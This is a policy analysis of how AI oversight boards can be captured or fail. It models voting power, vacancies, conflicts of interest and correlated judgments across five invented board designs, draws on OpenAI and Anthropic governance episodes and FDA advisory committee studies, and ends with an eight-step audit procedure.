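In the first row, Ben sees that a limited release would lose the final vote to a full release, his last choice, so he votes to withhold in the first round. Withholding then wins the final vote. Looking ahead changes the result in every row, but the order of the votes still determines it. Each member has a Banzhaf measure of 0.5 throughout, so the measure doesn't capture the chair's advantage.

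A chair can keep a question off the agenda. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws limited this by letting any two directors call a special meeting. An AI oversight board's charter could also let any two members put a motion to a vote. The charter could set the order of votes too, before anyone knows which proposals are coming.

A member who stands aside from a vote can still influence the agenda. Zilis testified that OpenAI's board considered a large energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. ABC7 News reports that both men disclosed their interests and didn't vote, but that Zilis thought the proposal was unlike the other deals the board had considered.

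### Information, money and staff

McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that directors "had real doubts" about what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Both directors had lost a dispute with Altman, and they gave these accounts in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

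The directors also had no investigators of their own. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outsiders and didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with several of the people named in the memo, and testified that this hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

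A developer can mislead a board with true results by choosing which ones to show. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of passing each of six independent safety tests. If the board picks three tests in advance, the model passes all three 12.5% of the time. If the developer runs all six and picks which three to report, it can show the board three passes 66% of the time. The charter should therefore require the developer to register its tests in advance and hand over every result.

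The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic give their overseers different kinds of access.

| Body | Published access | What the access leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, under the 2016 bylaws | May inspect books and records for a purpose related to their role | Directors must know what to ask for |
| Chair of OpenAI's safety committee, under the California memorandum | May observe the for-profit board's meetings and see its information on safety | The for-profit board may not have the information itself |
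| Anthropic's trustees | Receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company | Notice of a major transaction doesn't reveal a failed safety test |

None of these rights guarantees a budget or staff, though Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement may provide them. An oversight board needs enough money to hire its own testers and lawyers, under a budget that the developer can't cut during a dispute. In their 2022 lawsuit, Ben & Jerry's independent directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. An oversight board also needs the right to question employees without their managers present.

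People outside the board can also pressure individual members. Toner said a company lawyer tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Independent lawyers and insurance against legal costs would make such pressure less effective.

### What happened when researchers removed conflicted votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve drugs, and some of these experts have financial ties to drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members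 recused themselves.

The researchers then recounted the votes at 76 meetings about particular drugs, leaving out everyone with a conflict of interest. In most meetings the margin became less favourable to the drug, but no recount changed whether the majority favoured or opposed it.

If removing the conflicted votes doesn't change the outcome, those votes were not decisive as a group, but the conflicts may still have done harm. Suppose a committee votes 9–3 for a drug and four of the nine have conflicts. Removing their votes leaves a 5–3 majority, but this recount can't show whether the four persuaded any of the other five. A single conflicted vote is also more likely to be decisive on a smaller board. If a board of seven approves a release by 4–3, removing one conflicted yes vote produces a tie.

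Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined the votes of almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. On average, members had a 52% chance of voting for a company's product. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who served on an advisory board only for that company. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

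These are correlations, and companies may choose advisers who already like their products. But if the pattern held on an AI board, it would affect the board's decisions. If seven members each independently have a 52% chance of voting yes, a majority approves a release 54% of the time. If two of them have an 84% chance instead, a majority approves it 74% of the time. A conflict-of-interest rule should therefore be strictest for people who advise only the developer under review.

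### Signs to monitor

A charter can require a regular count of events that may reveal hidden influence, including proposals that never reach a vote. Someone outside the developer should keep the record.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Few dissenting votes | Members may be deferring to one another or relying on one source | Whether the cases were simply easy |
| Management rarely loses | The board may be approving whatever it receives | Whether the developer submits only proposals it expects to pass |
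| Items withdrawn before a vote | The developer may be avoiding recorded defeats | Whether the board's questions led it to fix a real problem |
| Frequent emergency procedures | Somebody may be avoiding notice or full attendance | Whether the emergencies were real |
| Seats left unfilled | Somebody may benefit from the current balance | Whether the delay is deliberate |

A board's rate of dissent has to be compared with the rate expected if its members judged independently. Seven independent members who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous in only 8% of votes. If the evidence is so clear that each is right 95% of the time, they would be unanimous in 70%. A reviewer can tell these cases apart better by having outside experts judge a sample of the same evidence than by looking at the votes alone.

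If a board votes rarely, the fact that management has never lost a vote is weak evidence that the board lacks influence. A board that refuses 14% of proposals on average still has about a 5% chance of approving 20 in a row. Counting withdrawals alongside refusals gives a fuller picture, especially if the record includes the board's questions and any changes the developer made before resubmitting.

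OpenAI's bylaws allowed decisions by written consent, which let four directors act before Altman could organise against them. A developer's allies could use the same emergency procedure to remove a critic. The board's records should show who asked to use the procedure and whether members who weren't consulted objected afterwards.

A board should recount its winning and blocking coalitions as soon as a seat becomes vacant. At OpenAI, a recount in March 2023 would have shown that removing a director now took four votes instead of five, eight months before four directors voted to remove one.

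## Five board designs compared

Thresholds, vetoes, group rules and appointments interact, so a designer has to compare whole boards. These five invented boards each combine them differently:

- A has five members and needs three votes.
- B has seven members and needs five votes.
- C has nine members in three groups of three and needs five votes, with at least one from each group.
- D has seven members and needs four votes, including that of a veto holder.
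- E has seven directors who decide by majority. Five trustees, also deciding by majority, appoint four of them and can replace those four at any time.

Figures without a named source are new calculations. They apply every threshold to all seats, including vacant ones, and assume that each uncaptured member votes yes or no independently with equal probability unless stated otherwise. The last two rows of the table assume that one seat opens each year, an outsider fills it, and nobody leaves early. On board E, only trustees' seats open.

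| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people who can carry a motion | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 directors, or 3 trustees |
| Fewest people who can block a motion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 directors, or 3 trustees |
| Power to act | 0.500 | 0.227 | 0.459 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| Two allies want a motion to pass: success rate | 87.5% | 50% | 70% or 73% | 47% or 81% | 81% or 87.5% |
| Two allies want a motion to fail: success rate | 87.5% | 97% | 83% or 79% | 84% or 100% | 81% or 87.5% |
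| Power to act with one seat vacant | 0.313 | 0.109 | 0.328 | 0.250 or zero | 0.344 |
| Fewest people who can block with one seat vacant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 directors |
| Years until the outsider can carry a motion | 3 | 5 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 3 |
| Years until the outsider can block a motion | 3 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 |

Where C has two success rates, the first is for allies in the same group and the second for allies in different groups. The 73%, for example, comes from three steps:

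1. The seven other members can vote in 128 ways, and in 99 of these at least three vote yes, which gives the motion five votes.
2. In five of the 99, nobody from the third group votes yes.
3. That leaves 94 ways out of 128.

On D, the higher success rates apply if one of the two allies holds the veto seat. If the veto seat is the vacant one and the charter still requires its holder's vote, D can't pass anything.

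On E, the first success rate is for two captured directors and the second for two captured trustees, assuming that the trust's four directors vote as the trust decides. Leech describes Coleman's 1973 rule for such cases, which multiplies a person's power inside an institution by the institution's power in the larger body. Each trustee has a Banzhaf measure of 0.375 within the trust. The trust decides every majority vote of the directors, so its measure is 1 and each trustee's power over the company is also 0.375. If seven directors vote independently, each has only 0.313. If one of the trust's four board seats is empty, the trust's measure falls to 0.875 and each trustee's power to 0.328.

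E has the same figures as A when counted in trustees. A second tier therefore adds no protection if the directors do whatever the trust wants.

### When a release needs approval

If a model stays off the market until the board approves it, the developer has to get a motion passed, and B is the strongest design. The developer must win over five people under B, and with two allies it succeeds only half of the time. C also requires five people, but a developer with two allies in different groups succeeds 73% of the time, because it can get the other three votes from seven remaining members instead of five.

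D comes third. Carrying a motion takes four people, including the veto holder. If the veto holder is independent, two allies of the developer succeed only 47% of the time, slightly less often than on B. This protection depends on the veto holder, and the success rate rises to 81% if the developer wins her over. A and E are the weakest, since three members of A or three trustees of E are enough.

Board D is the easiest target for a rival who wants to keep the developer's models off the market. The rival needs to capture only the veto holder on D, but three people on any of the other boards.

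### When a release goes ahead unless the board halts it

The developer now wants to block a halt, so the rows on blocking apply. B drops from the strongest design to one of the weakest. Two allies defeat 97% of halts on B, compared with 87.5% on A. D becomes the weakest because the veto holder can block every halt alone.

The next table orders the designs from hardest to easiest for the developer to capture, assuming it wins over the holders of the most useful seats. In design E, these are the trustees.

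| Measure | Release needs approval | Release goes ahead unless halted |
|---|---|---|
| People to win over | B and C, then D, then A and E | A, B, C and E, then D |
| Success rate with two allies | B, C, D, then A and E | C, then A and E, then B, then D |

With two allies, B's order relative to both A and C reverses between the two columns. The values for A and E stay the same because a simple majority rule works the same way for both motions. C does fairly well in both columns, but three allies who fill one of its groups can defeat every halt.

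An analyst who used a power index to compare D with the other boards could miss how exposed its veto seat is. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out five requirements for how a sound measure should treat members who can block a motion alone. The Banzhaf measure fails four of them and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, while the newer Recursive Measure meets all five. The analyst can avoid the problem by listing the smallest blocking coalitions instead.

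### If members think alike

All these figures could depend on the assumptions behind them. Petróczy and Csató (2026) provide one model for testing this in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*. They varied the share of the population that must support an EU decision from 51% to 80%, and the number of states that must support it from 11 to 20. Some combinations raised the power to act from 13.2% to 20.8% without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5%. A test should therefore track both the power to act and how power is divided, since a rule change can greatly affect the first while hardly affecting the second.

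The coin-flip assumption is the easiest to doubt. Kaniovski's *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory* uses US Supreme Court votes to argue that the evidence overwhelmingly refutes independence. Petróczy and Csató consider a shared leaning closer to how EU governments vote. They cite Philip Straffin's 1977 result that when voters share a leaning, a voter's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley–Shubik index instead of the Banzhaf measure.

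In the next table, the uncaptured members have a shared leaning, so each votes yes with the same randomly drawn probability. The coin-flip figures are in brackets. The developer's two allies again hold the seats most useful to it.

| Design | Power to act | Two allies obtain an approval | Two allies defeat a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 (0.500) | 75% (87.5%) | 75% (87.5%) |
| B | 0.375 (0.227) | 50% (50%) | 83% (97%) |
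| C | 0.482 (0.459) | 61% (73%) | 68% (83%) |
| D | 0.393 (0.328) | 67% (81%) | 100% (100%) |
| E, through trustees | 0.500 (0.500) | 75% (87.5%) | 75% (87.5%) |

Two allies have less influence on most boards, but the designs rank in the same order in every column. This drop fits the results of *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation* (Kaniovski and Das, 2015), which simulated every voting game with up to six players. Both main indices tended to overstate power when votes were positively correlated, though the Shapley–Shubik index was usually more accurate.

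B changes most when members lean the same way. It reaches five votes much more often, so the coin-flip figure of 0.227 understates how often it would act. If all uncaptured members always agree, two allies get their way 50% of the time on every design, except that a captured veto holder on D still defeats every halt.

### If members judge well or badly

Suppose no member is captured and each independently judges a system correctly either 60% or 80% of the time. Each design can still pass a motion it should reject or reject one it should pass.

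| Design | Wrongly passes, 60% accuracy | Wrongly fails, 60% accuracy | Wrongly passes, 80% accuracy | Wrongly fails, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31.7% | 31.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| B | 9.6% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| C | 24.0% | 31.1% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| D | 18.2% | 50.8% | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| E, directors judging for themselves | 29.0% | 29.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

If releases need approval, a motion that wrongly passes puts an unsafe system on the market, and design B is safest at both levels of accuracy. If releases go ahead unless the board halts them, a motion that wrongly fails leaves an unsafe system running. Designs E and C do best in this case, while B leaves 58.0% of unsafe systems running when accuracy is 60% and 14.8% when it is 80%.

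When members are right 60% of the time, D approves fewer unsafe systems than C, but at 80% C makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. A veto holder who is right 80% of the time stops at least a fifth of the motions that should pass, which limits D's performance. But if the veto holder is right 95% of the time and the other six members 80%, D wrongly passes 0.5% of motions, about the same as B, and wrongly fails 6.6%, less than half of B's rate. A designer who can't identify such a person in advance has little reason to choose D.

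These error rates also assume that members vote according to their own evidence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove that for members who want the same thing, this is rational only if the threshold is the best one available. Suppose that half of the submitted systems are unsafe and a wrongful approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If seven members are each right 80% of the time, the best threshold is five, which is B's threshold. If they are each right 60% of the time, the best threshold is seven, so members of B would have a reason to vote no even when their own evidence favoured approval. B's figures are therefore less reliable at 60% accuracy than at 80%.

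Shared mistakes could remove the advantage of a larger board. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give a formula for the accuracy of a simple majority when every pair of votes has the same correlation, c. For n members who are each right with probability p, correlation lowers the board's accuracy by

½ × (n − 1) × c × (p − ½) × s,

where s is the rate at which the accuracy of an independent board rises with p. The table compares A with E's seven directors at a correlation of 0.15.

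| Members' accuracy | A, independent | A, correlated | E, independent | E, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% | 88.9% |

With weak judges, the seven directors lose their lead over A's five members once the correlation exceeds about 0.12, but they stay ahead with good judges. Kaniovski and Zaigraev also model boards whose members become both more skilled and more alike over time. Under their baseline assumptions, a board of three or five eventually becomes less accurate than one person learning alone, and only boards of seven or more can do better. This counts against A, although the model uses assumed learning curves rather than records of real committees.

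### If two members leave at once

Two resignations on the same day, perhaps in protest, leave the boards in these positions:

| Design | Power to act | Fewest people who can block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | One |
| B | 0.031 | One |
| C, both from one group | 0.172 | One |
| C, from different groups | 0.211 | Two |
| D, veto holder remains | 0.156 | One |
| D, veto holder leaves | Zero | Not applicable |
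| E, two directors leave | 0.188 | Two |

A and B now need unanimity. If releases need approval, the immediate danger is delay. If releases go ahead unless halted, a single ally of the developer can block a halt on A, B or D, and also on C if that ally is the last member of a depleted group. E holds up better than A, B and D because its full board can pass a motion without three of its seven votes, so after two departures one refusal can't block a motion.

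A threshold based on the members in office would keep A working, but two of the three remaining members could then pass any motion, so a developer with two allies would need no other votes. If the developer instead fills the two empty seats on any of these boards, it has the two allies described in the main table.

### If every member serves the same term

The main table favours large boards because it assumes one opening a year, which means five-year terms on A and nine-year terms on C. If everyone instead served seven years and the openings were evenly spaced, an outsider who filled every opening could carry a motion after 5.0 years on B, 4.2 on A or through the trustees of E, 4.0 at the earliest on D and 3.9 at the earliest on C. C would go from being joint slowest to capture to being the fastest, because its openings would come more often and its threshold is a smaller share of its seats.

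B remains the hardest board to extract an approval from in every test that separates the designs, and a poor choice for halts, ranking fourth or last by its allies' success rate and by its errors. D's exposure to a captured veto holder doesn't depend on the assumptions either. C's good results for both kinds of motion are less secure because they require long terms and three groups that no single outsider can fill. Whether E improves on A depends on whether its directors think for themselves.

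A charter can set a different threshold for each motion, so a seven-member board could approve releases by B's rule and order halts by simple majority, as E's directors do. Two allies would then obtain an approval 50% of the time and defeat a halt 81% of the time. None of the five designs does as well for the board on both motions when the developer picks the most useful seats.

### Auditing a real board

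The same calculations can check a board that already exists. An auditor could proceed in eight steps:

1. Choose a date and list who holds every seat on that day, on the board and on every body that appoints or removes its members.
2. Turn the governing documents into a voting rule for each type of decision.
3. Find the fewest people who can carry each motion and the fewest who can block it, including any route through appointments or removals.
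4. List members who may vote together, such as relatives, colleagues or people with the same funder, and calculate how often each bloc would get its way.
5. Repeat the calculations with one and two vacancies, choosing the seats whose loss would do the most damage.
6. Repeat them with a shared leaning among members and under each plausible reading of an unclear clause.
7. Compare the results with the board's record of votes, absences and withdrawn proposals.
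8. Report which results change with the assumptions, and repeat the audit whenever a member joins or leaves.

In the fourth step, the auditor should distinguish between two kinds of bloc, as *Annexations and Alliances* does. An outsider who controls two votes has annexed them, and the success rates above describe this case. Members may also choose to form an alliance, which can benefit them even if the bloc has less voting power than its members had separately. An auditor who looks only for bribes or orders would miss such a pact. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, calculate the power of individual bloc members in an imaginary legislature of 100. An auditor can do the same to see who controls a bloc from inside.

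The sixth step should also cover neighbouring thresholds. Leech and Machover did this for an EU council of 27 members, tracking how blocking power and the ability to act changed as the threshold rose from 51% to nearly 100%. For a board of seven, the same analysis needs only four rows.

Anthropic's documents show why a charter alone isn't enough to analyze voting power. According to loops, the certificate in force in early October used the term "Founders" but left its definition to the unpublished voting agreement. An investors' rights agreement, also unpublished, probably gave one director further powers. The 33 exhibits to the later public filing revealed more, including that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets,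 which could make directors reluctant to delay a profitable model even though it gives Google no vote.

Stock exchange rules can matter too. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president on the committee. An auditor who assumed the usual listing rules applied would have recorded the wrong players in the contest over the designated director.

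The auditor should demand these documents:

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Charter, bylaws and every amendment | Thresholds, quorums, tie-breaks, and who can change them |
| Trust, voting and investors' rights agreements | Promises about whom to appoint, definitions, and powers to override the board |
| Share register and proxies | People who vote shares that belong to others |
| Committee charters and exchange exemptions | Who can delay or refuse a nomination |
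| Funding, supply and employment contracts | Payments or jobs that depend on a release |
| Appointment letters, terms and resignations | When seats open, who fills them, and why members left |
| Conflict disclosures | Ties between members, or between a member and the developer |
| Agendas, minutes and votes | Withdrawn proposals, absences, and decisions taken without a meeting |
| Budget and staff contracts | Whether the developer can cut the board's money or advice |

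Press reports can help an auditor find documents but can't replace them. Bilanz, for example, reported that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, while the opening summary of Anthropic's filing gives it only the power to elect and remove directors. The two accounts would produce different voting games, because a trust with a direct veto could block a release without first replacing any directors.

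The burden of proof should lie with the developer that relies on the board. If the developer withholds a document that could show who can overrule the board, the auditor should calculate the board's power by assuming the document contains the plausible clause that gives the board the least power, then publish the result with the name of the missing document.
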